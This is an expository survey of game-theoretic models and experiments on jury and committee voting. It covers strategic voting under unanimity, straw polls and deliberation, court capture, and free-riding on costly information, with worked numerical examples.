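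Another objection is that jurors have no precise prior probability of guilt. Ryan (2019), in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, gave them a range of priors instead and assumed they are ambiguity-averse, judging each way of voting by its expected result under the least favourable prior. He proved that, except in the equilibrium where everyone always votes to acquit, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant still stays above some positive level however large the jury becomes.

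Ambiguity can make the verdict uninformative about guilt. Suppose the jurors consider both errors equally bad, and the range of probabilities of guilt they consider possible includes one half after either signal. In one of Ryan's equilibria, each of 12 jurors ignores her signal and votes "guilty" with probability 0.944, so the jury convicts half of the guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones. The jurors accept this because it protects them against the worst case, giving them a one-half chance of a correct verdict whichever prior is right.

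### A jury experiment

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Students guessed which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held seven blue and three red. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen jar, a signal of precision 0.7, and then voted for a colour. Everyone in a group earned more if the group's decision was correct, and the two kinds of mistake cost the same, so $q$ was 0.5.

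The groups had three or six members and decided by majority or by a rule that required a unanimous vote to choose one of the colours. That colour corresponds to "guilty" in the table, which covers the rounds without a straw poll.

| Rule | Jurors | "Guilty" votes after an "innocent" signal | Predicted | "Guilty" votes after a "guilty" signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 3 | 36% | 31% | 95% |
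| Unanimity | 6 | 48% | 65% | 90% |
| Majority | 3 | 6% | 0% | 97% |
| Majority | 6 | 21% | 0% | 98% |

Students voted against "innocent" signals much more often under unanimity, and more often in the larger groups, as the theory predicts. This is hard to explain if people simply vote according to their own evidence. But many students still followed their "innocent" signals when the theory predicted they would vote "guilty" about two thirds of the time.

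The group decisions fit the theory less well. Groups that needed a unanimous vote to convict made fewer wrongful convictions than majority-rule groups did, whereas the theory predicts the opposite for groups of six. The voting rates in the table explain why. If students voted independently at those rates, a group of six that needed unanimity would convict an innocent defendant about 5 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 19 percent. If the group needed only four votes, it would do so 24 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 7 percent.

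Small individual errors can have a large effect under unanimity, because one mistaken "innocent" vote is enough to acquit. In groups of six that needed a unanimous vote to convict, students who received a "guilty" signal voted "innocent" 10 percent of the time, which the theory predicts should never happen. At the observed voting rates, those groups would acquit about 79 percent of guilty defendants, compared with the 48 percent the theory predicts.

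Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey could explain both the individual votes and the group decisions with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people make more mistakes when mistakes do them less harm, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. Very large juries then pose little danger to the innocent, but only because they hardly convict anyone. If each of 100 jurors voted to acquit by accident 5 percent of the time, the jury would convict less than 1 percent of defendants.

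In other rounds, each group held a straw poll before the binding vote. Most students reported their signals truthfully in the poll, and their final votes then depended mainly on its result. Groups that needed a unanimous verdict to convict therefore convicted more of the guilty. Real jurors can tell one another much more than which colour they saw, so the rounds without a poll are a poor guide to how real juries behave.

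Feddersen has been similarly cautious about the original result. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, he calls the model abstract and warns against using it to argue for abolishing unanimous verdicts, partly because it leaves out deliberation.

### When a unanimous vote should acquit

Under Talmudic law, the Sanhedrin acquitted the accused in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan argues that such a rule makes sense when a ruler may have captured the court.

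In Dewan's model, a ruler controls the bench with probability $\lambda$, and its $n$ judges then vote unanimously to convict whether or not the accused is guilty. Otherwise the judges vote according to independent signals of precision $p$. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote to convict is

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)p^n + \lambda}{(1-\lambda)(1-p)^n + \lambda}$$

The smaller of the two benches the Sanhedrin used for capital cases had 23 judges. If $p = 0.7$, 23 free judges would all vote to convict a guilty defendant only about once in 3,650 trials. With a 1 percent chance of capture, a unanimous vote to convict therefore almost always comes from a captured bench. Its likelihood ratio is 1.03, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. A vote of 22 to 1 has a likelihood ratio of about 53 million, because a dissent can come only from a free bench.

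If judges vote strategically, the Sanhedrin's rule reverses the incentive in the 1998 model. Its judges voted from most junior to most senior. Suppose the last of 23 judges sees 22 votes to convict. If he adds his own, the accused goes free, so he should vote against the verdict he wants. The rule therefore never prevents a free bench from reaching a conviction that its last judge wants, and only captured benches lose their convictions.

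The rule may also discourage rulers from capturing the court. Suppose a conviction is worth $B$ to a ruler, controlling the bench costs $\kappa$, and arranging a convincing dissent costs a further $\delta$. If a unanimous vote convicts, the ruler gains from capture whenever $B > \kappa$. Under the Sanhedrin's rule, the ruler gains only if $B > \kappa + \delta$. Dewan proved that acquitting when the vote to convict is unanimous is the best rule available if $\delta$ is high enough and wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals.

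The argument's weak point is its assumption that a dissent is expensive for the ruler. A ruler who controls 23 judges could presumably order one of them to vote the other way. Dewan replies, using theories of vote-buying, that it is more expensive to keep control of a bench with a dissenter, because an opponent can more easily overturn a narrower margin. This is plausible if someone else is competing for the judges' votes, but less so if the ruler has no rivals.

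The calculation also assumes that free judges hardly ever agree. Suppose instead that free judges all see the same evidence and therefore vote unanimously to convict half of the guilty and 1 in 10,000 of the innocent. With the same 1 percent chance of capture, a unanimous vote would be substantial evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of about 50. Rules that treat too much agreement as suspicious, including those proposed for panels of biased advisers, therefore require a good estimate of how often honest people would agree. An American jury deliberates until it agrees or gives up, so its unanimous verdict is no sign of capture. The votes its members would have cast before deliberating would be more informative.

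## Talk and straw polls before the vote

Jurors in the 1998 model vote against their signals because they have to guess what the others know, but real jurors can ask each other. Coughlan modelled their discussion as a straw poll, in which each juror secretly casts a non-binding vote, everyone learns the totals, and the jurors then cast their binding votes.

Suppose again that 12 jurors have signals of precision 0.7, that conviction must be unanimous, and that they consider both kinds of error equally bad. If they answer the poll honestly, they all want to convict when it shows at least seven "guilty" signals. If they acquit otherwise, the jury convicts 4 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 12 percent of guilty ones, compared with 21 and 48 percent without a poll. These error rates are the same under any other voting rule, because the jurors all vote alike after the poll. No juror gains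 by lying, because the others use her signal exactly as she would.

The jurors' thresholds of reasonable doubt can differ somewhat, as long as everyone needs the same number of "guilty" signals to convict. In this jury, the probability of guilt is 0.5 if the signals are tied, 0.845 if they favour guilt by seven to five, and 0.967 if they favour it by eight to four. Jurors with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.8 therefore both need seven "guilty" signals, while a juror with a threshold of 0.9 needs eight. Agreement is harder when the signals are less precise. At a precision of 0.55, a split of seven to five gives a probability of only 0.6, so the jurors with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.8 would no longer need the same number of signals.

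### One strict juror

Three jurors have signals of precision 0.8 and decide by majority. Two of them have a threshold of 0.5 for the probability of guilt at which they would convict, and the third has a threshold of 0.9. The probability of guilt is 0.8 after two "guilty" signals out of three and 0.985 after three, so two "guilty" signals are enough for the first two jurors, but the third needs all three.

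If everyone answers the poll honestly, the two lenient jurors convict whenever at least two of the three signals are "guilty", and they can outvote the strict juror. Her report matters only when their signals differ. In that case, honestly reporting a "guilty" signal makes the probability of guilt 0.8, which is enough for them to convict but not enough for her to want a conviction. She therefore reports "innocent" whatever her signal, and the others learn to ignore her report. This leaves the lenient jurors with two signals, and their chance of a correct verdict falls from 0.896 to 0.8.

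Requiring a unanimous vote to convict would protect the strict juror from being outvoted, but then the lenient jurors would lie. A lenient juror with an "innocent" signal knows that the strict juror will convict only if all three reports are "guilty", so her own report matters only when the other two are "guilty". In that case she wants a conviction, so she reports "guilty" too. Coughlan shows that when jurors know they need different amounts of evidence, no voting rule can guarantee that they all report honestly.

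### Does the voting rule still matter?

Besides answering a single poll, jurors can talk for several rounds, in public or in private. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allowed every possible form of free talk and asked which outcomes could occur in equilibrium, where an outcome is the probability of conviction for each combination of the jurors' private information. They proved that in a jury of $n$, all rules that require between 2 and $n-1$ votes to convict have the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

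The proof takes any equilibrium under one of these rules and adds a trusted mediator, to whom each juror privately reports what she knows. The mediator works out the verdict that the original equilibrium would have produced and tells everyone to vote for it. If the others obey, one juror's vote cannot change the result, so she has no reason to disobey. Her incentive to report honestly depends only on how her report affects the verdict, which is the same as in the original equilibrium. The same arrangement works under every other non-unanimous rule.

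The jurors can also manage without a mediator by announcing their information publicly in a single round and then all voting for the resulting verdict. If the outcome requires a random verdict, two jurors can produce it by each announcing a random number between 0 and 1, adding the two numbers and dropping any whole part. Neither can bias the result by choosing her own number, because the other juror's number is random.

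Unlike the other rules, unanimity lets a single juror block a conviction, so each juror will obey an instruction to convict only if she prefers conviction given that instruction. Every equilibrium outcome under unanimity is therefore also possible under the other rules, but the reverse may not hold.

In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, talk removes a difference between voting rules. Four jurors have signals of precision 0.75. Two have a threshold of 0.4 and two a threshold of 0.6, so the two pairs disagree when the signals are tied. If two votes are enough to convict, there is an equilibrium without talk in which the first three jurors follow their signals and the fourth, who has a threshold of 0.6, always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts when at least two of the first three have "guilty" signals.

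If conviction takes three votes, the fourth juror would have to vote "guilty" every time to produce the same verdicts. But if her signal is "innocent", her vote is pivotal only when the four signals are tied, and the probability of guilt is then one half, which is too low for her to convict. With a mediator, all four jurors can vote for whatever verdict the first three signals support. If the mediator tells the fourth juror that this verdict is conviction, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.64 or more even if her own signal is "innocent", so she is willing to vote "guilty".

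The result also covers choices among more than two options. With at least four voters, plurality voting, the Borda count (which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking) and several other common methods have the same set of equilibrium outcomes when voters can talk freely beforehand. But that set contains many outcomes, including some where the group ignores its evidence, so two committees with different rules may still decide differently. Gerardi and Yariv conclude that a designer's main task is to steer the group towards a good equilibrium.

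The weak point is the unanimous vote at the end. Gerardi and Yariv themselves describe a jury of 12 with no private information, in which nine members want to acquit and three want to convict. Under any non-unanimous rule, it is an equilibrium for all 12 to vote to convict, even though nine of them oppose that verdict and could not lose by switching. If jurors never cast such votes, the verdict depends on the voting rule, with the defendant convicted when three votes are enough to convict and acquitted when four or more are needed.

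Gerardi and Yariv reply that their result survives without such votes if there are no partisans. Every juror must be open to persuasion by what the others know, and her own information must sometimes be able to change her mind. With 12 jurors and signals of precision 2/3, any thresholds between 0.001 and 0.999 meet these conditions. But Gerardi and Yariv check only whether a juror's whole plan makes sense before the discussion begins. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) object in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* that such a plan may still require her to vote against the verdict she prefers after the discussion. For a secret ballot, it seems more realistic to assume that jurors vote for the verdict they prefer at that point, and then the voting rule can again affect what they are willing to say.

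### Uncertainty about what others want

In the example with one strict juror, everyone knew who she was. Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed that jurors who are unsure of one another's preferences may report honestly, but not when conviction requires a unanimous vote.

In their example, each of three jurors is either strict or lenient. A strict juror wants to convict only if all three signals are "guilty", and a lenient juror wants to convict if at least one is. Each juror knows her own type and thinks that each of the others is strict with probability $h$. The jurors hold a straw poll and then vote by majority.

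Suppose the others report honestly and a lenient juror has an "innocent" signal. By reporting "guilty" instead, she changes the verdict in two situations:

- Both of the others are strict and have "guilty" signals. Her lie supplies the third "guilty" report they need, and they convict, as she wants.
- Both of the others are lenient and have "innocent" signals. Her lie persuades them to convict a defendant whom all three would acquit if they knew the truth.

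The gain from lying in one situation is as large as the loss in the other, so she should be honest if the harmful situation is at least as likely:

$$(1-h)^2\left[p^3+(1-p)^3\right] \ge h^2\,p(1-p)$$

A strict juror with a "guilty" signal faces the mirror image of this problem. At $p = 0.8$, both types report honestly if $h$ is between about 0.36 and 0.64. The range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52 at $p = 0.6$ and widens to between 0.19 and 0.81 at $p = 0.95$. Precise signals help because they usually agree, which makes it more likely that a lie will mislead jurors who share the liar's preferences. (Austen-Smith and Feddersen note that signals must be more precise if jurors' payoffs also vary with the strength of the evidence.)

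When conviction must be unanimous, the lenient juror can still block a conviction by voting to acquit, even if her lie persuades two other lenient jurors to convict. A lie can therefore only help her, so she will lie if there is any chance that another juror is strict.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved a general version of this result. When any member can keep the status quo by voting against a change, everyone will disclose their evidence fully only if all members know that they would always agree after seeing the same evidence. The theorem assumes that some evidence would convince everyone to support the change, and that members agree on which signals favour it more strongly. If their standards may differ, sometimes one member will already want the change, another won't, and slightly stronger evidence would persuade them all. The member who wants the change then has an incentive to exaggerate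 her evidence, since she can still veto the change if the discussion changes her mind.

Many people expect the opposite because they think a jury that needs everyone's vote has to listen to everyone. Austen-Smith and Feddersen quote an Australian court that defended unanimity for this reason. Their theorem covers rules with a default, such as acquittal whenever jurors disagree, so it does not apply to juries that can hang.

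They also argue that a committee that wants full disclosure should not make members declare their biases before the discussion. In the example, knowing who is strict and who is lenient would bring back the incentive to lie. A real committee might still prefer such declarations, because they help members decide whose reports to discount.

Talk can make decisions worse. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002), in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, compared voting with and without talk in a committee of three whose members weigh their private interests against a common good. Under unanimity, in some equilibria with talk, the committee rejects an option that every member would support if they saw all the committee's evidence, a mistake it would have avoided without talk. They found no such harm under majority rule.

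### Should straw polls be banned?

So far, the group has decided on its own behalf. A manager who appoints a committee may worry that its members will use private discussion to get the decision they want instead of the one she wants. Ali and Bohren (2019, *Should straw polls be banned?*) asked whether she would gain by stopping them from talking before they vote.

A university dean lets a committee decide whether to hire a candidate. Half of all candidates are good, and three experts are available, each with a signal of precision 0.8. The dean considers a bad hire nine times as bad as missing a good candidate, so she wants to hire only if the probability that the candidate is good exceeds 0.9. The experts all want to hire if it exceeds 0.6.

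If the experts can talk, they share their signals and vote together for whatever they prefer, so the voting rule makes no difference. The dean can only choose how many experts to appoint. Three experts hire whenever at least two signals are favourable, but two experts hire only when both are. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates, where the dean loses 9 points for each bad hire and 1 for each good candidate missed.

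| Committee | Bad hires | Good candidates missed | Cost to the dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts who talk | 52 | 52 | 520 |
| Two experts who talk | 20 | 180 | 360 |
| Three honest votes, all needed to hire | 4 | 244 | 280 |

The dean would most like three experts to vote according to their own signals under a unanimity rule, but banning talk doesn't achieve this. An expert with an unfavourable signal would be pivotal only if the other two had favourable ones, and the candidate would then be good with probability 0.8, which is enough for her to vote to hire. The experts do best for themselves if one of them always votes to hire and the other two follow their signals. The committee then hires exactly when those two signals are favourable, and the dean's cost is 360, the same as with two experts who talk.

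Ali and Bohren proved that this holds in general when the dean chooses the committee's size and the number of votes needed, and the experts play the equilibrium they like best. Without talk, that equilibrium almost always has some experts following their signals and the rest ignoring theirs. The dean could leave out the experts who ignore their signals and let the others talk.

Banning talk can help the dean if she cannot choose the committee's size. If she has to appoint all three experts, for example, banning talk and requiring a unanimous vote reduces her cost from 520 to 360. A ban can also help if the experts cannot agree in advance on which of them will ignore her own signal, or if the dean can use an unusual voting rule, such as giving some experts' votes more weight. The argument for allowing talk is therefore strongest for small committees whose members know one another well, where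 a ban would also be hardest to enforce.

### Experiments with free and costly talk

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested how free talk affects group decisions made by simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Members shared a goal in some groups and had conflicting interests in others. The rules led to significantly different results when members could not talk, broadly as the theory predicts. Talk made these differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. Participants made their messages public and consistently revealed their private information.

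People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts when they know their preferences differ. In the experiment in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2020), members who knew they had different preferences each sent one message and then voted. The vast majority reported their signals truthfully and tended to support the option that most of the reported signals favoured. A more sophisticated minority consistently lied and voted in their own interest. Straw polls may therefore work better in practice than Coughlan's condition implies, as long as sophisticated members remain few.

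Talk also takes time, and members may prefer to skip it. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in *The Value of Consensus*, studied this with 485 participants in Rome. Groups of five tried to identify a box of coloured balls from private draws, each a signal of precision 0.7. Each member earned 100 points if the group was right and nothing otherwise. Members could discuss the choice in an online chat, which was free for some groups and cost each member 20 or 60 points a minute for others.

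The experiment compared majority rule with two unanimity rules. Under the veto rule, the group chose red only if all five members voted for it, and otherwise chose blue. Under the consensus rule, either colour needed all five votes, and a group that failed to agree earned only 1 point per member.

Consensus is very hard to reach without talk, because five independent signals all agree only 17 percent of the time. Members who followed their signals would earn about 18 points on average. If they pooled their signals, they would be right 84 percent of the time, so talk is worth about 66 points to each member. Under majority rule, talk should be worth nothing, because five honest votes already combine the signals perfectly. Under the veto rule, the predicted value of talk is 17 points.

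| Cost of talk | Rule | Groups that talked | Decisions that fit the combined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Majority | 100% | 96% |
| Free | Veto | 90% | 86% |
| Free | Consensus | 100% | 94% |
| Low | Majority | 49% | 76% |
| Low | Veto | 33% | 77% |
| Low | Consensus | 99% | 83% |
| High | Majority | 53% | 87% |
| High | Veto | 7% | 71% |
| High | Consensus | 100% | 82% |

When talk was expensive, groups talked much less under the majority and veto rules, but almost every consensus group still talked. Consensus groups failed to agree in 1 percent of rounds when talk was free and in 16 percent when its cost was high. These failures are counted as bad decisions in the table. When consensus groups did reach a decision at the high cost, the decision matched their combined signals 97 percent of the time.

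With both costs combined, consensus did significantly better than the veto rule, but it did significantly better than majority rule only when failures to agree are left out. In later rounds, one member of each group drew three balls instead of one. At the low cost, these groups chose the wrong box 10 percent of the time under consensus, 19 percent under majority rule and 31 percent under the veto rule.

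Members gave up points for this accuracy. When the cost of discussion was high, consensus groups talked for an average of 17.5 seconds in the rounds without a better-informed member, which used up about 17 points per member. Puca and colleagues suggest that consensus may suit juries because society gets better verdicts while the jurors bear the burden of discussion.

An important limitation of the comparison is that the requirements for the chat also differed between voting rules. Under consensus, one member could start the chat, and all five had to agree to end it. Majority rule required three members to start it, and the veto rule required all five. These requirements, as well as the voting rules, probably explain part of the difference in how often groups talked. A committee that decides by majority could still let any member call for a discussion.

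### When to stop deliberating

Committees often use discussion to gather new evidence as well as to share what members already know. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) models a committee that keeps collecting information until enough members vote for one of two options. Delay leaves members worse off, and they differ in their patience and in the evidence they would need before choosing either option.

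In a simplified example, five committee members watch public signals arrive one at a time, each correct with probability 0.6. Two members are ready to decide once one option leads by one signal, one needs a lead of three, and two need a lead of five. Under majority rule, the committee stops at a lead of three, after about 8 signals on average, and is right 77 percent of the time. Under unanimity, it stops at a lead of five, after about 19 signals on average, and is right 88 percent of the time.

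If the member in the middle loses patience and also accepts a lead of one, the majority stops after the first signal and is right only 60 percent of the time, while a committee that needs unanimity waits as long as before. Chan and colleagues also found that impatient members have disproportionate influence under majority rule. In their model, deliberation lasts longer and decisions are more accurate when members are more patient, their preferences are more diverse, or the rule is closer to unanimity.

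More accurate decisions are not always worth the wait. Under unanimity, the members who are hardest to persuade determine how long the whole committee deliberates. Chan and colleagues found that all members of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than use a rule such as unanimity.

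## Free-riding on costly information

To become informed, jurors have to follow days of testimony and committee members have to read long files. In the models described so far, everyone receives a signal without effort. When getting a signal takes effort, each member does all the work for her own but shares the benefit with the whole group, so she may prefer to rely on other people's work.

### What a signal is worth

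A committee chooses by majority between two options that are equally likely to be right, and a coin toss settles ties. Each member values a correct decision at 1 and can privately buy one signal of precision $p$. Members who buy a signal vote for the option it favors. The rest abstain, because uninformed votes would only add noise.

A signal improves the decision only when the other votes are tied. In that case, the coin would be right half the time, while the member's vote is right with probability $p$. (If she turns a one-vote lead into a tie, the evidence is equally strong on both sides, so the coin is no better than the lead was.) The signal is therefore worth

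$$\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\times\Pr(\text{the other votes are tied})$$

For $p = 0.7$, this gives the following values when everyone else on the committee buys:

| Members | Chance that the others tie | Value of one member's signal | Accuracy if all buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.084 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.265 | 0.053 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 0.185 | 0.037 | 0.874 |
| 9 | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.901 |

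If a signal costs 0.03, seven members will buy one. An eighth buyer would gain nothing, because seven votes cannot tie, and if nine members bought signals, each would gain less than the signal cost. With seven buyers, the group is right about 87 percent of the time, however many more members join. In a committee of nine, two more signals would cost 0.06 in total but raise accuracy by 0.027, which is worth 0.245 to the nine members combined.

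There are also equilibria in which only one, three or five members buy a signal, rather than seven. If one member buys, a second signal alone adds nothing, so no one else has a reason to buy just one more. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, point out that a group can get stuck with one signal of this kind even when signals are free.

### When a larger jury decides worse

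The seven buyers in the example must know that they are the ones who should buy. In 2003, Kaushik Mukhopadhaya studied juries whose members cannot coordinate in this way and all follow the same strategy. He found that adding jurors to such a jury can make its verdict less accurate.

At a cost of 0.03, a committee of seven has an equilibrium in which every member buys a signal. In a committee of nine, each member buys with a probability of about 0.47. The other eight then tie 15 percent of the time, which makes a signal worth exactly its cost. About four members buy on average, but sometimes only one or two do. Accuracy is 80 percent, down from 87 percent with seven members, and a very large committee would be right only 79 percent of the time.

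Mukhopadhaya used this result to answer American judges who had argued that juries of six are inferior to juries of twelve. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, found that the case against large juries depends on which equilibrium the jurors play. If some jurors never pay attention and the others know it, accuracy levels off instead of falling as the jury grows. The inattentive jurors prefer the most accurate of these equilibria, but the attentive ones would rather share the work among more jurors, so no equilibrium is better for everyone.

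They also counted the jurors' effort as a cost to society. In their example, each signal has a precision of 0.75 and costs 0.1, and a third juror to acquire one would gain only 0.094. Accuracy minus total cost is then highest with a single juror, which suggests that a judge alone could do better than any jury. That conclusion relies on a high cost and on counting the benefit of a correct verdict only once, although many people may share it.

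The voting rule also affects members' incentive to acquire information. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studied a designer who chooses a committee's size and the number of votes needed to overturn the status quo. For a given voting rule and accuracy of information, there is a best committee size. Persico also proved that, whatever the members' preferences and the cost of information, requiring a very large majority or unanimity can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough.

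Koriyama and Szentes explain why members have little reason to acquire imprecise signals when change requires a unanimous vote. In a committee of 12, a member's vote then matters only if the other 11 all vote for change. If change is right and they vote according to their signals, this happens 2 percent of the time when each signal is 70 percent likely to be correct, but 57 percent of the time when each is 95 percent likely to be correct.

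Disagreement among members can strengthen their incentive to acquire information. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee acquires more information. If the designer can choose both the members and the rule, the best committee decides by unanimous vote. One member with a moderate bias has the decisive vote, and the others, who are extremely opposed to her, provide the information.

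### Rational ignorance in large electorates

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters in large elections have little reason to inform themselves, because a single vote is so unlikely to matter. Martinelli showed in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003, published 2006) that an electorate can choose well even if each voter learns almost nothing.

In Martinelli's model, each voter chooses how much to learn. A voter who chooses quality $x$ receives a signal that is right with probability $1/2 + x$, at a cost $C(x)$ that rises faster and faster as $x$ increases. She improves her information until the cost of a further small improvement, $C'(x)$, equals the chance that her vote is pivotal times the value of a correct result. In a large electorate this chance is tiny, so the result depends on how cheap the first scraps of information are:

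| Cost near zero information | Example | Accuracy of a very large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| $C'(0) > 0$ | $x + x^2$ | 0.5 |
| $C'(0) = 0$ and $C''(0)$ infinite | $x^{1.5}$ | 0.5 |
| $C'(0) = 0$ and $C''(0)$ positive and finite | $x^2$ | 0.741 |
| $C'(0) = 0$ and $C''(0) = 0$ | $x^3$ | 1 |

In the first case, nobody learns anything once the electorate is large enough. In the third, the limit depends on the cost function and on the value of a correct result. The limit is 0.741 when that value is 1 and there are almost no partisans, and it rises towards 1 as the result becomes more important to voters.

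To see why $x^2$ and $x^3$ give such different results, let $N$ be the number of voters. The right side's expected lead is $2xN$ votes, and the lead's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{N}$, so the expected lead is about $2x\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations. The chance of a tie is at most about $0.8/\sqrt{N}$. With a cost of $x^2$, voters set the marginal cost, $2x$, equal to the chance of a tie, so the expected lead can't exceed about 0.8 standard deviations.

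If the cost is $x^3$, voters instead set $3x^2$ equal to the chance of a tie. If the lead stayed below some fixed number of standard deviations, that chance would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Then $x$ would shrink only in proportion to $1/N^{1/4}$, and the lead would eventually exceed any fixed number of standard deviations. The lead must therefore keep growing by that measure, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

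Martinelli calculated that with a cost of $x^3$, each of 101 voters is right 58.2 percent of the time and the majority is wrong 4.7 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figures are 53.2 and 2.0 percent. The same equations imply that with a million voters, each would be right only 50.15 percent of the time, but the majority would be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. As in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's large elections, the vote is almost always close.

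But a large electorate can do worse than a single voter. In the examples with $x^2$ and $x^3$, a voter deciding alone would acquire perfect information and always be right, while a large electorate facing a cost of $x^2$ is wrong a quarter of the time.

Koriyama and Szentes object that information often has a fixed cost. A reader pays the full price of a newspaper even if she only glances at it, and a juror has to sit through the trial even if she ignores it. With any fixed cost in Martinelli's model, a large electorate is no longer almost certain to choose correctly. Martinelli assumed that the first scraps of information are nearly free because voters come across political information in their everyday lives and only have to pay a little attention to it. This is plausible for a prominent election, but less so for a technical question on the same ballot.

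*Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin* (2014) shows that majority elections may also fail to aggregate information when some voters are better than others at acquiring it. Educating voters as the electorate grows can partly correct this, and so can restricting the vote to the most competent, if someone can identify them.

### Rules that reward effort

A designer might get more people to inform themselves by committing to a rule that sometimes ignores the evidence. Gerardi and Yariv (2007) proved in *Information Acquisition in Committees* that, when the cost of a signal is low enough and more people are available than the most accurate rule could motivate to acquire one, the best rule does not always make the most accurate decision the reports allow.

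Suppose a signal has a precision of 0.7 and costs 0.028, slightly more than the 0.027 that each of nine buyers would gain from it under majority rule. With ordinary voting, seven members buy a signal and the group is right 87.4 percent of the time. The designer instead appoints nine members and requires each to report for one side. She follows the majority unless the reports split five to four, in which case she chooses the minority's side with probability 0.136.

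These reversals lower accuracy by 1.33 percentage points if all nine members buy, and by 1.41 points if one of them makes up a report. The difference is just enough to make buying worthwhile, and the group is right 88.8 percent of the time. But at a cost of 0.03, the designer would have to reverse almost half of the narrow decisions, which would lower accuracy to 85.4 percent, and a group of seven would be better.

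If the designer could see who had acquired a signal, she could threaten to decide against the evidence whenever anyone failed to acquire one. Gerardi and Yariv show that with enough members, this threat would get everyone to acquire a signal, so she would never have to carry it out. But jurors cannot easily prove that they paid attention. Koriyama and Szentes also doubt that most committees could commit to a rule that wastes evidence, since members who share a goal would want to use whatever they had learned.

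Asking people one at a time can work better. Gershkov and Szentes proved in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (2009) that the best procedure for a group with a common goal is to ask members in random order to acquire and report a signal, without telling them their place in the order or what others have reported. If the designer must always make the best use of the reports, she stops asking once the evidence is strong enough, and the strength she requires falls with each report.

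In a simpler version, the designer keeps asking people from a large pool until one side leads by three reports. At a precision of 0.7, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time and needs 6.4 signals on average, whereas seven signals gave 87.4 percent. A member who knows only that she has been asked gains 0.0302 by buying a signal instead of making up a report, so she is willing to pay 0.03.

The secrecy is essential because if she knew that one side led by a single report, she could report for the other side without buying any information. The two sides would be tied again and the group's accuracy would still be 92.7 percent, so she would have no reason to pay.

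Another possibility is to pay members. In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada studied committees whose members can buy more accurate information at a rising cost, and found that the most accurate committee must be small, even if members are paid.

### The harm from an oversized committee

Koriyama and Szentes worked out how much a committee designer loses by appointing too many people. The committee members share a goal, decide simultaneously whether to buy a signal, and then make the best use of all the signals they bought. In the main examples, signals vary in strength, so one member may be almost sure while another has only a slight suspicion.

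Let $k^*$ be the best committee size. Any larger committee, even in its worst equilibrium, serves society better than a committee of $k^*-2$ in which every member buys a signal. The proof requires that each extra signal adds less than the one before, and that the ratio of each gain to the previous gain rises. In one example, the decision affects 100 people and the best committee has 12 members, so any committee of 13 to 100 members does better than a committee of 10. A designer who is unsure of the best size should therefore risk making the committee too large rather than much too small.

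The guarantee does not hold when signals have only two values, because the gains from successive signals are then uneven. In the earlier example, the gains are 0.2, 0, 0.084, 0 and 0.053. The nine members who randomised were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for five members who all bought a signal. Oversized committees are therefore safest when members can tell one another how strong their evidence is, instead of just naming a side.

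### What people do in the laboratory

In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) tested the incentive to free-ride by varying group size and the cost and precision of signals. Participants voted by majority and could not abstain. Each session lasted 25 rounds and had just enough people for two groups, which the experimenters reshuffled every round.

When signals were noisy, participants bought more of them than the theory predicts. They free-rode so little that larger groups generally did better, contrary to the prediction. When signals were perfect, behaviour was much closer to the theory, and larger groups did worse.

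A calculation from their equations shows that if a perfect signal costs a tenth of the prize for a correct decision, each member should buy one 77 percent of the time in a group of three but only 37 percent of the time in a group of seven. The larger group would be right 85 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the smaller one.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that risk aversion, together with ordinary mistakes that everyone expects others to make, best explains the extra purchases. People may also have ignored the possibility of free-riding. In another experiment, described in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues also found that people collected too much information when they had to decide on the amount in advance.

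Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017), in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, found the opposite. Their participants in Mexico City voted in committees of three or seven, under majority rule or a unanimity rule, and could abstain. Each learned her own randomly drawn cost of information before deciding whether to buy it. As predicted, they bought more information under majority rule than under unanimity, but less overall than the theory predicts.

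Many participants who stayed uninformed voted anyway, although under majority rule they should have abstained. Some people often bought signals and abstained when they had none, while others rarely bought signals and usually voted. Elbittar and colleagues explain this with a model in which some members treat their hunches as evidence. They estimate that about 40 percent of participants did so in three of the four combinations of committee size and voting rule, and that people made random mistakes 20 to 25 percent of the time.

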